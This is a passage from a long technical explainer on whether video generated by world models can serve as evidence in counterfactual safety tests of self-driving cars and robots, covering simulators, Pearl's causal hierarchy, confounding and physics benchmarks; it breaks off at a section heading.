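# Generated video as evidence in counterfactual safety testing

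## What is a counterfactual safety test, and what does generated video add to it?

A counterfactual safety test changes one thing about a situation that a robot or self-driving car has been in, to find out how it would then have ended. Engineers have run such tests for years on closed tracks, on recorded drives and in physics-based simulators. More recently, they have started to run them in video produced by a generative model. During 2026, the robotaxi operator Waymo, the chip maker Nvidia and the Chinese car maker XPeng all described systems in which driving software reacts to generated camera images, and Google DeepMind has tested its Gemini Robotics software in much the same way inside its video model Veo. Testing in generated video is cheap and injures nobody, but it is much less clear when a crash in the video, or the absence of one, is evidence about what would happen on a real street.

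A robotaxi is driving on a main road when a truck approaches from a ramp on its right. The taxi slows, the truck pulls in ahead of it, and both drive on. Someone at the company who reviews the recording may wonder whether the taxi was too timid and could safely have gone first. Waymo says one use of its video-based simulator, the Waymo World Model, is to check whether its software "could have safely driven more confidently instead of yielding". The recording is not enough to answer this, because it shows a truck driver who had a gap to pull into. If the taxi had kept its speed, there would have been no gap, and the driver might have braked, failed to look, or pulled out anyway.

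### How testers answered such questions before

The most direct method is to stage the merge again on a closed track. The tester chooses the speeds and the gap, and since the brakes, tyres and road surface are real, nobody has to model them. The truck driver is harder to reproduce, because on a track he is an employee who knows that a test is under way. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists other drawbacks of physical driving: cost, risk and the impossibility of repeating a run exactly. Track tests are still useful when most testing is done in simulation. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes using them to check that the company's simulated car behaves like the real one, for example under hard braking. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a proposed UN regulation would require virtual, track and real-world tests together.

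Replaying the log is cheaper: the tester feeds the recorded sensor data back to the driving software, lets the software choose a different course, and checks whether the car's new path crosses anyone else's recorded path. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports this test for 6.1 million miles driven in Arizona with a safety operator at the wheel. Each time the operator had taken over, Waymo simulated what the car would have done alone. More than 99.9% of these simulations ended without contact. The rest produced 29 simulated contacts, which Waymo published alongside 18 real ones.

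In a plain replay, the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the taxi does. This makes the merge test invalid, because the recorded truck pulls into the space that the taxi originally left for it. A taxi that no longer leaves the space collides with the truck every time, although the real driver might well have braked. Schwall and colleagues had the same problem with cars following behind. Where paths overlapped, they replaced the recorded motion with a model of how people avoid collisions, which had a response time and limits on braking and swerving. The model gave a single response to each situation, though real drivers differ, and Schwall and colleagues call the results "informative, but not definitive".

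A physics simulator builds the scene from parts instead of using a recording. CARLA, an open-source simulator common in driving research, keeps an explicit state, which is a list of the objects in the scene with their positions, speeds and physical properties. It computes the next state from the present one. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets this out in the notation of control theory for comparison with video models. The state x changes as ẋ = f(x, u), where u is the control input, and the sensors read y = g(x). The tester can double the truck's mass or halve the grip of the road, then run the scene again with everything else unchanged. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, chose CARLA because it can run the same world under several actions, while reality shows only one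 outcome per event.

*FlexDrive* (2025) notes that such environments take a great deal of manual work and often do not look real, which matters when the software under test steers by camera. The truck driver's behaviour also now follows a rule that a programmer wrote. *DriveE2E* (2025) lists as a limit of computer-controlled traffic that its reactive models may be unstable or unrealistic.

Reconstruction recovers the look of the place by fitting a three-dimensional copy of the street to the images from one drive, then rendering it from new camera positions. The copy is now usually a cloud of small, coloured, partly transparent blobs, a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting. Half a kilometre of road takes about six million blobs in the dataset from *WildCity* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The copy looks good from where the car has been, but worse from other viewpoints. Han, Jia and colleagues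 (2024), in *Extrapolated Urban View Synthesis Benchmark*, fitted reconstructions to drives in one lane and compared the renderings with real images from another. A standard measure of pixel accuracy fell by about 25% on average across nine methods. For camera directions absent from the training images, a measure of perceptual error rose by more than 60%. A taxi that goes first stays in its lane, so the road might still look right, but its rear camera would now need to show the front of a truck that the original cameras saw mostly from behind.

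### From noise to video

A video generator is a model that produces video from text, an image or earlier frames. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes the whole chain for one such model, which makes it a convenient example.

Raw video holds too many numbers to work on directly, and an encoder therefore compresses it first. In the single-camera version of OmniDreams, eight frames become two "latent" frames, grids of numbers from which a decoder can restore the picture. Training then consists of damage and repair. A compressed clip x and random noise ε of the same size go into a blend,

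x_t = (1 − t)x + tε,

where t runs from 0 (the clean clip) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the blend and has to predict ε − x, the direction that leads from the clip to the noise. To generate a new video the process runs in reverse. It begins with pure noise, the network supplies a direction, the program takes a step the opposite way, and so on until a clean clip remains. OmniDreams, after extra training for speed, needs two steps.

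Without conditioning, this procedure would generate an arbitrary street scene. Conditioning means giving the network a description, such as a wet road at night, and an opening image along with the noisy clip. Because descriptions and images matched their clips during training, the network learns to remove noise in a way that produces a video fitting both. It generates longer videos in chunks, using recent frames as input for each chunk. The single-camera model uses the previous 24 frames, or 0.8 seconds, plus the first frame of the video.

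A world model, in the sense that matters here, is a video generator that also takes actions as input and predicts what the cameras would see next. XPeng's *X-World* (2026), for instance, takes the recent past from several cameras together with a list of future driving actions, and returns the video that each camera would record. Wang and colleagues write the general form as

O_{t+1} ~ P(O_{t+1} | O_{1:t}, A_t),

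which reads: draw the next observation from a probability distribution that depends on all observations so far and on the current action. Some models accept other changes in mid-run. Ball and Spencer (2025), in *Genie 3*, present typed events in Google DeepMind's model of that name as a way to "model counterfactuals".

The world model's formula has no x, the variable for physical state. CARLA steps a list of physical variables forward, while the world model steps frames forward and uses past frames in place of the state. It has no separate variables for the truck, its mass, the friction of the road or the force on the brakes, so the tester can neither read nor set them. A prompt can mention a heavily loaded truck, and the video may show one low on its springs, but whether it then takes longer to stop depends on what the network has learned from footage. Wang and colleagues give the example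 of a falling apple, where one cannot tell whether it falls because the model has captured the physics or because the prompt said so. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, accordingly treat video as a partial and lossy view of an underlying world. Hidden state is anything that affects the outcome but does not show in the frames, such as mass, friction or a driver's intention.

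Some driving systems restore part of the list. Nvidia pairs OmniDreams with a separate simulator, AlpaSim, which keeps a map and a box for every road user, and OmniDreams generates a realistic scene from them. This lets a tester place the truck exactly. But the box has only a size and a heading, not a weight, and if it follows the truck's recorded path, the test repeats the error of log replay, even though the video looks more realistic. A traffic model can move the boxes instead, but then the truck driver's behavior is again only as realistic as that model.

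Generated video mainly adds appearance. It can show snow, floods, an elephant in the road, pedestrians whose legs move properly, and views from places the car never went. Nvidia tested these new views by running the same car paths through OmniDreams and through its own reconstruction-based simulator, NuRec. The two were comparable close to the recorded route, but further away NuRec's reconstructions deteriorated sharply and OmniDreams's video held up much better. The comparison used Fréchet video distance, which measures how much a set of generated clips differs from a set of real ones. Clips can score well on it by looking like ordinary traffic, even if they are wrong about whether a particular truck would have braked.

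### Putting the driving software inside

The policy is the program under test, and it turns what a car or robot senses into actions. A rollout is one course of events from a given starting point, either generated or recorded.

In an open-loop test, the tester fixes the actions beforehand, such as holding 50 km/h for four seconds. The taxi in the video will then not brake even if the truck is already across its path. The tester can use such a run to assess whether that exact manoeuvre would have ended in contact, but it is a poor test of software that would have reacted. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes the first version of NAVSIM, a common driving benchmark, as open loop. Its policy plans once from recorded images and gets no feedback while the plan is carried out.

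In a closed-loop test, the policy receives each new frame and reacts to it. With OmniDreams, the policy receives the latest images and plans a path. AlpaSim moves the car along that path and redraws the map and boxes from the new position. OmniDreams then generates matching frames, which go back to the policy. The four-camera version generates 16 frames at a time, so in Nvidia's comparison of policies, each policy could revise its plan only once every 533 milliseconds. At 54 km/h, a car travels eight metres in that time, which is a long way during a merge. In *X-World 1.6* (2026), XPeng starts its closed-loop runs from a stretch of recording before the event, to give the policy time to perceive and respond.

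Robot tests follow the same pattern. In *Inertial Video World Models* (2026), a policy told to open or close a drawer receives one real image and then only generated frames, for up to 113 steps. A person judges from the last frame whether the drawer is in the right position.

In a closed loop, the generator builds on its own earlier output, including its mistakes, so its video can drift away from real footage. Over 20-second rollouts, the Fréchet distance between OmniDreams' video and real footage rose from 96 in the first five seconds to 268 in the last five, even after training designed to slow the drift.

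### Hazard, comparison, rate

How good the video has to be depends on what the tester wants to claim. The most modest claim is that a hazard exists, meaning that the merge could go wrong in some way if the taxi goes first. One credible example is enough to support it. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) calls the search for such an example falsification, and defines it as finding conditions x under which the system's behaviour f(x) violates a safety requirement ψ. To be credible, the example must show the truck doing something a real truck could do, in images close enough to real ones that the policy would have acted the same way on the road. The example need not be typical. The tester can check it on a track afterwards, so a wrong video wastes only a little time. A thousand uneventful rollouts do not support the claim that there is no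 hazard, because the generator may never produce a driver who fails to look.

To say that system A is safer than system B, the tester has to count failures, and the counts for the two systems have to be wrong by similar amounts. If the true failure rates are p_A and p_B, and the generated tests misstate them by e_A and e_B, the difference that the tester sees is

(p_A − p_B) + (e_A − e_B).

Suppose A actually fails in 4% of merges and B in 8%. If the generator leaves out half of each system's failures, the measured rates are 2% and 4%, and A still ranks as safer. If it leaves out a quarter of A's failures and three quarters of B's, the measured rates are 3% and 2%, and the company picks the worse system. This could happen if B tends to fail in ways the generator renders badly, such as light contact.

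Nvidia offers some evidence that OmniDreams can be used to compare driving policies. It ran four policies through 501 scenes, changing only the source of the images, and found that they ranked the same by total incidents in OmniDreams as in NuRec. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that OmniDreams is, as Nvidia puts it, "a faithful proxy of the real world". NuRec is also a simulator, and incidents counted only while the car was within four metres of its recorded path. Three of the four policies were the same model with four, two and one cameras, and they ranked in that order, which one might have guessed.

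The most demanding claim is that the system fails at a specific rate, p. Similar errors no longer cancel here, so the generator's own error has to be small. In the drawer tests of *Inertial Video World Models*, the best of five world models missed the robots' real success rates, measured in separate physical trials, by 15 percentage points on average, and the worst missed by 42. More rollouts would not have helped much, since they only narrow the statistical margin around the wrong number. A collection of hazards does not establish a failure rate either. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) points out that estimating the rate also turns up individual failures, but the reverse does not hold. Falsification, the search for individual failures, tends to converge on a single one, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous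 Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

A rate also needs something that no video contains. Formally it is an average,

P_fail = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}],

in which the bracket counts 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and each condition x weighs as much as it occurs in the world. Say that going first leads to contact in one merge out of 50 when the truck driver is not looking, and never otherwise. If 1% of truck drivers are not looking, the taxi has one contact in 5,000 merges; if 5% are not, it has one in 1,000. The 29 simulated contacts of Schwall and colleagues came with a frequency, because Waymo's cars had run into those situations in the course of 6.1 million miles on public roads. A scene that an engineer types into a prompt has none until someone finds out how often it occurs.

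## What does it take to answer a what-if question?

Whether the robotaxi could safely have gone ahead of the truck is a question about one driver on one occasion, so statistics about truck drivers in general do not settle it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl separated three levels of question in his book *Causality* (2000). *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on the book's first chapter, lists them with a symbol for each.

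Prediction, which Pearl calls association, concerns which things tend to occur together. P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among cases where x happened, such as the probability of contact in recorded merges where a taxi kept its speed. An intervention sets one thing in a scene to a chosen value and leaves the other causes alone. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of contact if the company made every taxi keep its speed, even when its software would otherwise have slowed it down. A counterfactual concerns one past event. P(y_x | x′, y′) is the probability of contact had the taxi kept its speed, given that it in fact yielded (x′) and both vehicles drove on unharmed (y′).

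Pearl computes all three from a single description, a structural causal model. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four things: a set U of background variables that nobody observes, a probability distribution P(U) over them, a set V of observed variables, and for each observed variable an equation

v_i ← f_i(pa_i, u_i),

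where pa_i stands for the other observed variables that act on it directly and u_i for its share of the background. All the chance in the model sits in U. Once U has its values, the equations settle everything else. To intervene on a variable, one deletes its equation and writes in a constant.

Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented drug for which the levels give very different figures. In their model, 74% of the patients who take the drug survive, against 32% of those who do not. Yet if a health official gave it to everybody, only 25% would survive, and if nobody took it, 40% would. The drug helps patients with a natural resistance to the disease and harms the rest, and doctors mostly prescribe it to the resistant ones. Footage of drivers who chose their own manoeuvres can mislead in the same way. At the counterfactual level, the drug would have saved about 2% of the patients who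 went without it and died.

Calculating that last figure takes three steps, which *"What if?" in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2023) traces to Pearl's book. Abduction uses everything observed, including the outcome, to update the probabilities of the hidden background. In the drug model, 75% of all patients lack resistance, but among those who died untreated the share is 98%. Action then changes the one thing in question, here by giving these patients the drug. Prediction runs the equations forward with the updated probabilities, and since the drug never saves a patient without resistance, only the remaining 2% live.

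Zhang and colleagues write the same procedure for driving video. H is the video up to the decision, F⁺ is what the cameras recorded afterwards, and w is the state of the world:

w ~ p(w | H, F⁺), then a′, then Y = G(w, a′).

G is the mechanism that turns a world and an action into an outcome. Suppose F⁺ shows the truck drifting across close in front of the taxi without indicating. That suggests the truck driver had not looked, so a replay in which the taxi goes first has to keep him inattentive.

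### Two models of one crash

A car on a narrow street has to swerve left or right. In model 1, a coin toss decides whether the car crashes regardless of which way it swerves, as if black ice covered either the whole street or none of it. In model 2, a coin toss decides whether a pedestrian steps left or right, and the car hits him if it swerves the same way.

| Hidden coin | Model 1, swerve left | Model 1, swerve right | Model 2, swerve left | Model 2, swerve right |
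|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | crash | crash | crash | no crash |
| Tails | no crash | no crash | no crash | crash |

Both models give a 50% crash rate for either action. Suppose the car swerves left and crashes, so the coin must have shown heads. In model 1, this means there was ice, and the car would also have crashed if it had swerved right. In model 2, it means the pedestrian had stepped left, and the car would have missed him if it had swerved right.

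More experiments would not show which model is true. If an engineer sent a million cars left and a million right, about half of each group would crash under either model. Each run has a new toss, and no run can send the car both ways under the same toss. A camera that showed the pedestrian would settle the question, so the example applies only to what the cameras don't capture.

Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example, adapted from Pearl, in which a patient took a treatment and died. Under one set of equations he would have died anyway, under another he would certainly have lived, and no trial can tell the two apart. By their causal hierarchy theorem, almost every structural causal model has a counterpart that predicts the same results for all interventions but gives a different answer to some counterfactual. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution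 has zero probability of being an exception. In one such exception, the action determines the outcome regardless of hidden circumstances, so experiments settle the counterfactual too.

The theorem does not determine how far apart the rival answers are, and sometimes they are close. Balke and Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, the online reissue of a 1994 conference paper, give the example of a party. Bob comes to 90% of the parties that Ann attends and stays away from 90% of those she misses. Tonight both are absent. Would Bob have come if Ann had? If his exceptions come from illness, the answer is 90%. If they come from anger at Ann, which makes him do the opposite of whatever she does, the answer is 100%, because his absence tonight shows that he is not angry. Balke and Pearl search all the models that fit the data and report the lowest and highest answers. These are 89% and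 100% for the party, a range narrow enough for most purposes, but 0% and 100% for the swerve.

The same reasoning limits how many crashes could also have happened under a different action. Suppose that in scenes of a certain kind, swerving left ends in a crash 50% of the time and braking 1% of the time. Then braking could have failed in at most 2% of the left-swerve crashes (1% divided by 50%), as long as the hidden circumstances did not influence the choice to swerve. When the alternative is nearly always safe, good intervention data come close to answering the counterfactual. When both actions fail at the same rate and that rate is 50% or less, as in the earlier swerve example, the alternative could have failed in anywhere from none to all of the crashes.

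### What a new seed changes

A video generator starts from random noise, which is fixed by a number called the seed. The tester can keep the opening frame and the action the same in every run, but the frame does not determine the hidden state, such as the truck's load or its driver's intention. One benchmark, *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026), includes scenes that have identical first frames but differ in an object's mass. The generator has to fill in the hidden state, and it may do so differently with a new seed, so that the driver brakes in one clip but does not look in the next.

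A clip made this way is one sample of "a scene like this". Zhang and colleagues call this direct prediction and write it p(Y | H, a′). Unlike the counterfactual, it leaves out F⁺, so the generator has no information about what the real truck did next and cannot use what that revealed about its driver.

*Twin Rollouts* (Ma, Shi and Xu, 2026) proposes keeping the seed and changing only the action. The two branches share their frames up to the moment of change and their noise from then on. Because the model generated the original rollout, the noise is stored and abduction is exact. The paper demonstrates the idea in a small grid world, with larger experiments to follow. However, the method replays events that the model generated. The real merge was not generated, so there is no stored noise for it, and working backwards from the recording recovers the noise only approximately.

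*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that even perfectly recovered noise need not stand for the same circumstances under a different action. For example, of two generators trained on the swerve, one might turn a given noise value into a crash whether the swerve is left or right, while the other turns it into a crash on the left and a miss on the right. Both generators produce crashes in half of their clips for each action and match the footage perfectly, yet they give opposite replays when the action is changed and the seed is held fixed. More footage or a larger network would not remove the ambiguity, because the footage never shows one event under two actions.

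### When "a scene like this" is enough

One credible sample of this kind is enough to show that a hazard exists, whether or not this particular truck driver would have looked.

Comparisons and failure rates do not need a replay either, because they are averages. The difference between two systems' crash rates is the same however the individual events are paired. Models 1 and 2 give different answers about every crash, but swerving left is exactly as dangerous as swerving right in both. Estimating a rate still requires hidden circumstances to appear in realistic proportions, which is hard to achieve but can be checked against intervention data.

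The weaker answer fails when the tester picks events by their outcome. Suppose a company collects 100 real crashes in which its old software swerved left, and asks how many the new software, which swerves right, would have avoided. With fresh seeds, about 50 of the generated clips end in a crash, so the company reports that the new software prevents half the crashes. But the new software prevents none of them if model 1 is true, and all of them if model 2 is true. The clips show how often swerving right leads to a crash on streets in general, while the company asked about these 100 crashes. This mistake is easy to make because crash files are an obvious source of test scenes.

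Average crash rates also don't show who gets hurt. Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, point out that recorded data cannot determine the probability that switching actions makes matters worse in a given situation. Under model 1, switching from left to right changes nothing for anyone. Under model 2, the switch saves every pedestrian the old software would have hit and hits every pedestrian it would have missed. A company that looks only at crash rates would see no difference between the two models.

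Crash reconstruction requires answering a counterfactual question. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* explains that a civil court counts a defendant as the cause of an injury if the injury would more likely than not have been avoided but for what the defendant did. Balke and Pearl likewise present liability for unsafe products as a use of their bounds. A generated video of the car braking a second earlier and stopping in time doesn't settle the court's question, because the same model might generate a collision with another seed. An investigator can do some of the abduction without a video model by weighing the truck and measuring the road's grip afterwards, then entering those values into a physics simulator. A standard video generator has no input for them. What the driver was about to do is hard to measure by any method.

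### Putting the hidden state back in

Several groups have responded to this problem by building causal structure into the model. Shen, Maksutova and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual World Models via Digital Twin-conditioned Video Diffusion*, turn an observed scene into structured text, use a language model to predict how a change would affect the rest of the scene, and generate video from the edited text. This lets users edit individual objects, but the language model's predictions of the consequences may be wrong.

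Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, learn the structure instead. Their systems predict a compressed description of the next image and do not generate video. The plug-in is a layer between the encoder and the predictor that sorts the description into variables and learns a matrix A of which variable influences which. A penalty,

tr(exp(A ∘ A)) − d,

with d the number of variables, is zero only if the influences form no loops. During training, the layer also has to match its variables to the simulator's true state, such as positions and velocities, where that is available.

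Ding and colleagues added the plug-in to eight models and tested each in four simulated settings: three bodies attracting one another by gravity, a chemistry task, flat shapes that push each other, and cubes that push each other. They changed something in a scene, for instance by moving one body, ran the simulator again, and had the model pick the resulting future from a set of candidates. On the gravity task, the average share of correct first choices rose from about 12% to 24%, and the best models went from about 11% to 41%. Across the 32 combinations of model and setting, the score rose in 21 and fell in 10, including a drop from 53% to 36% in one chemistry case.

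These gains in predicting interventions are real but uneven. However, the test does not require abduction. The model learns what the experimenter changed and predicts what follows, without having to infer a hidden circumstance from how an earlier run ended. The plug-in also depends heavily on the simulator's state labels. In one ablation on the gravity task, removing them cut the model's first-choice accuracy on futures where nothing was changed from 91% to 9%. Street footage has no such labels for friction or intent.

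*WhatIf*, a design for robot arms, does include abduction. From a recorded transition, one network infers the physics of the scene (the mass of each object and the friction between pairs of them) and the random disturbance at that moment. For each possible action, a second network produces a graph of which objects will act on which, and how strongly. In Yang and colleagues' example, a gripper pushes a red block into a blue one. The model estimates the blocks' masses and friction from how far they moved. To predict what a grasp would have done, it keeps those estimates, replaces the push with grasp contacts and, if the blocks no longer meet, removes the link between them from the graph. It then adds the calculated change to the recorded outcome, so an object that neither action reaches ends up exactly where it did in the recording.

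Training includes a consistency check called the round-trip loss. The model starts from the recorded outcome, predicts the outcome of another action, infers the hidden situation again from that prediction, and must then get back to the recording. The loss penalises a model that changes the hidden situation along the way. It can't be used to choose between the two swerve models, because both pass. Model 1 goes from crash to crash and back, and model 2 goes from crash to miss and back. Yang and colleagues prove with a similar pair that recorded data is not enough to choose between them. The choice has to come from the assumed graph, or from a simulator that can copy a state and run two actions under the same random seed. They plan such paired tests in CausalWorld, a simulated environment for robot manipulation, and in similar task suites, but the paper reports no results, so it is unknown how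 well the system recovers mass or friction.

*Counterfactual World Models* does report results, for a simpler method that reuses the effect of the hidden circumstances without identifying them. Its main illustration is a boat in an unseen current. An ordinary world model predicts where the boat will end up on average, μ(a) for the heading it took and μ(a′) for the alternative. If z is where it actually ended up, the estimate for the other heading is

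ẑ(a′) = z + μ(a′) − μ(a).

If the current carried the boat two metres further than expected, the formula assumes it would have done the same on the other heading. On four simulated tasks, which include a robot hand and a container of liquid, applying the formula raised the share of variance explained in the true counterfactual outcomes from 38–46% to 86–96%. A predictor given the simulator and its full state, but not the observed outcome, reached only about 50%.

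The formula relies on the action and the hidden disturbance acting as separate forces, like a propeller and a current. If a crash counts as 1 and no crash as 0, the formula gives 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 for the swerve. Here it always gives the same answer as model 1, which is always wrong if model 2 is true. Braking on ice is one of the paper's examples of where the method fails, because ice weakens the brakes in proportion to how hard the driver presses them instead of adding a separate force.

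The method also fails on contact. In a task where a pusher may or may not touch a block, the corrected predictions explained between −44% and 6% of the variance in the block's velocity, against 20–39% for predictions that ignored the outcome. The method works on the compressed descriptions of the outcome that image encoders produce (73–94% on the four tasks above), and better on positions and angles read out from them, but it fails on raw pixels. In the boat test, adding and subtracting raw images left a dark patch and a smeared copy of the boat, and the squared error was almost six times that of ignoring the outcome. A model that outputs video would therefore first have to turn its frames into a more compact description, and this would still not be enough for a collision.

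## Can a model learn cause and effect by watching video?

A video generator trained on road footage learns what drivers did and what happened next. The footage rarely shows why they did it, and the reason may also have affected the outcome. Statisticians call such a shared cause a confounder, and it can make a helpful action look harmful.

### Why braking can look dangerous

Suppose a company has 1,000 clips of cars passing a parked van. In 100 of them, a child is about to run out from behind the van. The camera does not show the child, but most of the drivers have noticed something. Drivers brake hard in 90 of these 100 clips, and in 10 of the other 900. When there is a child, 20% of the drivers who brake crash, as do 60% of those who don't. When there is no child, nobody crashes.

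| | Clips | With a hazard | Crashes | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver braked hard | 100 | 90 | 18 | 18% |
| Driver did not brake hard | 900 | 10 | 6 | 0.7% |
| Everyone has to brake hard | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 2% |
| Nobody may brake hard | 1,000 | 100 | 60 | 6% |

The first two rows describe the footage, and the last two describe what would happen if someone intervened. In the footage, crashes are 27 times as common after hard braking, even though hard braking prevents two thirds of them.

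A world model trained on these clips learns the first two rows, because they best predict what follows each action. When a tester runs a policy inside the model, it usually generates a child if the policy brakes, since 90 of the 100 braking clips had one, and almost never if the policy drives on. A policy that always brakes crashes in 18% of the generated runs instead of 2%, and one that never brakes crashes in 0.7% instead of 6%. The test makes the more dangerous policy look much safer. Training on more clips of the same kind would make these figures more precise but would not correct them.

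*Shaking the Foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes this error in sequence models that choose their own actions. Such a model learns from recordings of an expert who knew something the recordings leave out. When the model later picks an action, that action joins the sequence it predicts from, and the model treats it as evidence of whatever would have led the expert to pick it. Ortega and colleagues call the result a delusion, and their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which are not evidence about their causes. The same remedy applies in a closed-loop driving test, although the actions there come from a separate policy. That policy receives only the generated frames, so its braking cannot be evidence of a child who is not in them.

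If someone has recorded which clips had a hazard, the correct rate is easy to compute:

P(crash | do(brake)) = Σ_h P(crash | brake, h) P(h) = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9 = 2%.

The sum covers both cases, hazard and no hazard, and weights each by how common it is on the road as a whole rather than among drivers who brake. But footage seldom comes with the record this calculation needs, and Wu and colleagues point out that it often leaves out both the actions and the physical state.

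The amount of confounding depends on who was driving. If the recorded driver acted only on information that the generator also receives, the action adds no information, and the rates in the footage are the right ones. This is roughly true of a car whose software steers by camera alone, provided the generator gets all the same images, but not of a person who heard a siren or a robotaxi that also used laser sensors. The generator's memory matters too. A child who ran behind the van two seconds ago was on camera, but a model with a memory as short as that of the single-camera OmniDreams no longer has any record of her unless another input, such as a box for each road user, includes her.

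Choosing the actions at random also removes the problem. If a coin flip determined which cars braked in the 1,000 scenes, each half would contain about 50 hazards. There would be 10 crashes among the cars that braked and 30 among the others, which gives the true rates of 2% and 6%. No company can randomize braking beside parked vans on public roads, but a laboratory can randomize how a robot arm moves blocks.

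Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) describe two sides of the dispute in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* One side holds that predicting the next frame of a falling cup requires knowing that things fall, so training on prediction forces a model to learn physics. The other side replies that a model that only watches never sees the effect of an intervention, as a child does when playing with a toy, and so can hardly tell correlation from causation. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists it as an open question whether passive video is enough. The braking example supports the sceptics wherever people act on something the camera doesn't show. It is much less relevant to a ball rolling off a table, where nobody makes a choice and the first few frames determine most of what follows. Watching should work best for simple physics of this kind, which is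 what most of the measurements cover.

### Inside and outside the training range

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested video generators on very simple motion. Each clip showed a two-dimensional simulation of a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling in an arc. All the balls had the same density, so a model could infer their mass from their size, and it could infer their speed from the three opening frames. They trained models from scratch on up to three million clips, then compared the speeds in the generated video with those in the simulator.

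For the rolling ball, the average error was 0.012 when size and speed lay inside the training range. This was close to perfect, since measuring speeds from the simulator's own video gave an error of 0.010. Outside the training range, the error was 0.427. More training data did not reliably reduce it. For a mid-sized model, the error outside the range fell from 0.433 with 30,000 clips to 0.328 with 300,000, then rose to 0.358 with three million.

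The mistakes suggest that the models were copying the most similar training example. After training on fast balls that rolled in both directions, a model shown a slow ball might reverse its direction. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model could turn a red square into a ball. The models matched examples first by colour, then by size, speed and shape. This order is poorly suited to safety tests, because the outcome of a merge depends far more on a vehicle's speed than on its colour.

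The models did better on new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues used eight kinds of object, four at a time, and tested the models on combinations left out of training. The share of test clips that looked physically wrong fell from 67% when training covered six combinations to 10% when it covered 60, with ten times as many training clips. A generator trained on many trucks and many ramps may therefore handle a new pairing of the two, while an unusual closing speed is riskier. Commercial generators have a far wider training range than these small models, but the tester usually does not know where that range ends.

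Motamed and colleagues tested large video generators on real events using Physics-IQ, a benchmark of 66 staged scenes, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck standing in the middle. They staged each scene twice and filmed it from three angles. A model receives the opening, as one frame or up to three seconds of video, and has to generate the next five seconds. The score measures how closely the generated video matches the real footage in where, when and how much things move, and in its pixels. It is scaled so that the second take of the same experiment would get 100%. In the first results, from early 2025, the best model scored 29.5%, and how realistic a model's videos looked was unrelated to its score.

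Higher scores soon followed. A copy of the benchmark's leaderboard on Ecosyste.ms lists a model called MAGI-1 at 56.0% in April 2025. The model was given several opening frames; with a single image, it scored 30.2%. Much of that gap is probably because a still image does not show how fast anything is moving.

Some of the low scores came from flaws in the benchmark. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, checked the 198 test clips and found unclear or wrong descriptions for 69 of them and movement unrelated to the experiment in 59. One description, for example, had a platform turning when only the paintbrush on top of it turned. They rewrote the descriptions, masked the stray movement and gave every clip equal weight. This changed the ranking of six models considerably. The old and new rankings agreed at 0.46, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

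*Agentic Physics-Grounded Video Generation via Memory-Augmented In-Context Reasoning* (Guan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on the revised benchmark from October 2026. Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Super reached 42.7 from a single image, and the paper's own system, PhysRepair, reached 43.6. PhysRepair looks for the first physically impossible moment in a generated clip, works out the correct motion in a physics simulator, and regenerates only the part that the error affected. Because the scoring has changed, neither figure is comparable with the 29.5% or the 56.0%. In the component scores, Cosmos 3 Super got 57.4 for where things move, but only 32.5 for where and when together. In a video of a merge, both vehicles can follow the right paths, but whether they touch also depends on the timing.

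Even so, a clip can fail to match the reference video without breaking any law of physics. *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems* (Tragoudaras, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of real recordings of the same kind of event with slightly different starts. On a scale from 0 to 1, their overlap in space and time was only 0.010 for thrown objects and 0.021 for collisions.

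Tragoudaras and colleagues therefore test the laws directly. They filmed about 130 experiments with falling balls, pendulums, springs and the like, had generators continue the videos, and tracked the objects. One score measures how well the path fits the equation of motion, which for a falling ball is ÿ = −g. Another measures whether quantities that should stay constant do so, such as the ball's energy per unit of mass,

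E/m = ½(v_x² + v_y²) + gy.

A video can still get full marks if the ball starts faster than in the recording, but not if it slows down halfway. Real videos scored at least 0.96 on the first measure and 0.90 on the second. The best generator, a version of Wan2.1, had a combined score of 0.66, but it received both the first and last frames of the real video. The best score was 0.59 with only a few opening frames and 0.50 with a single image. Only the scores without the last frame matter for a what-if question, because that frame shows the outcome the tester wants to find out.

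The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and their errors were often crude. Some showed a book lying still on a slope, while others made a ball vanish in mid-fall or turned one apple into several. The models handled rolling and sliding better than collisions, possibly because those motions are more common in ordinary footage. Their weakness on collisions is a problem for anyone using them to work out how a crash would have gone.

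### Clips played backwards

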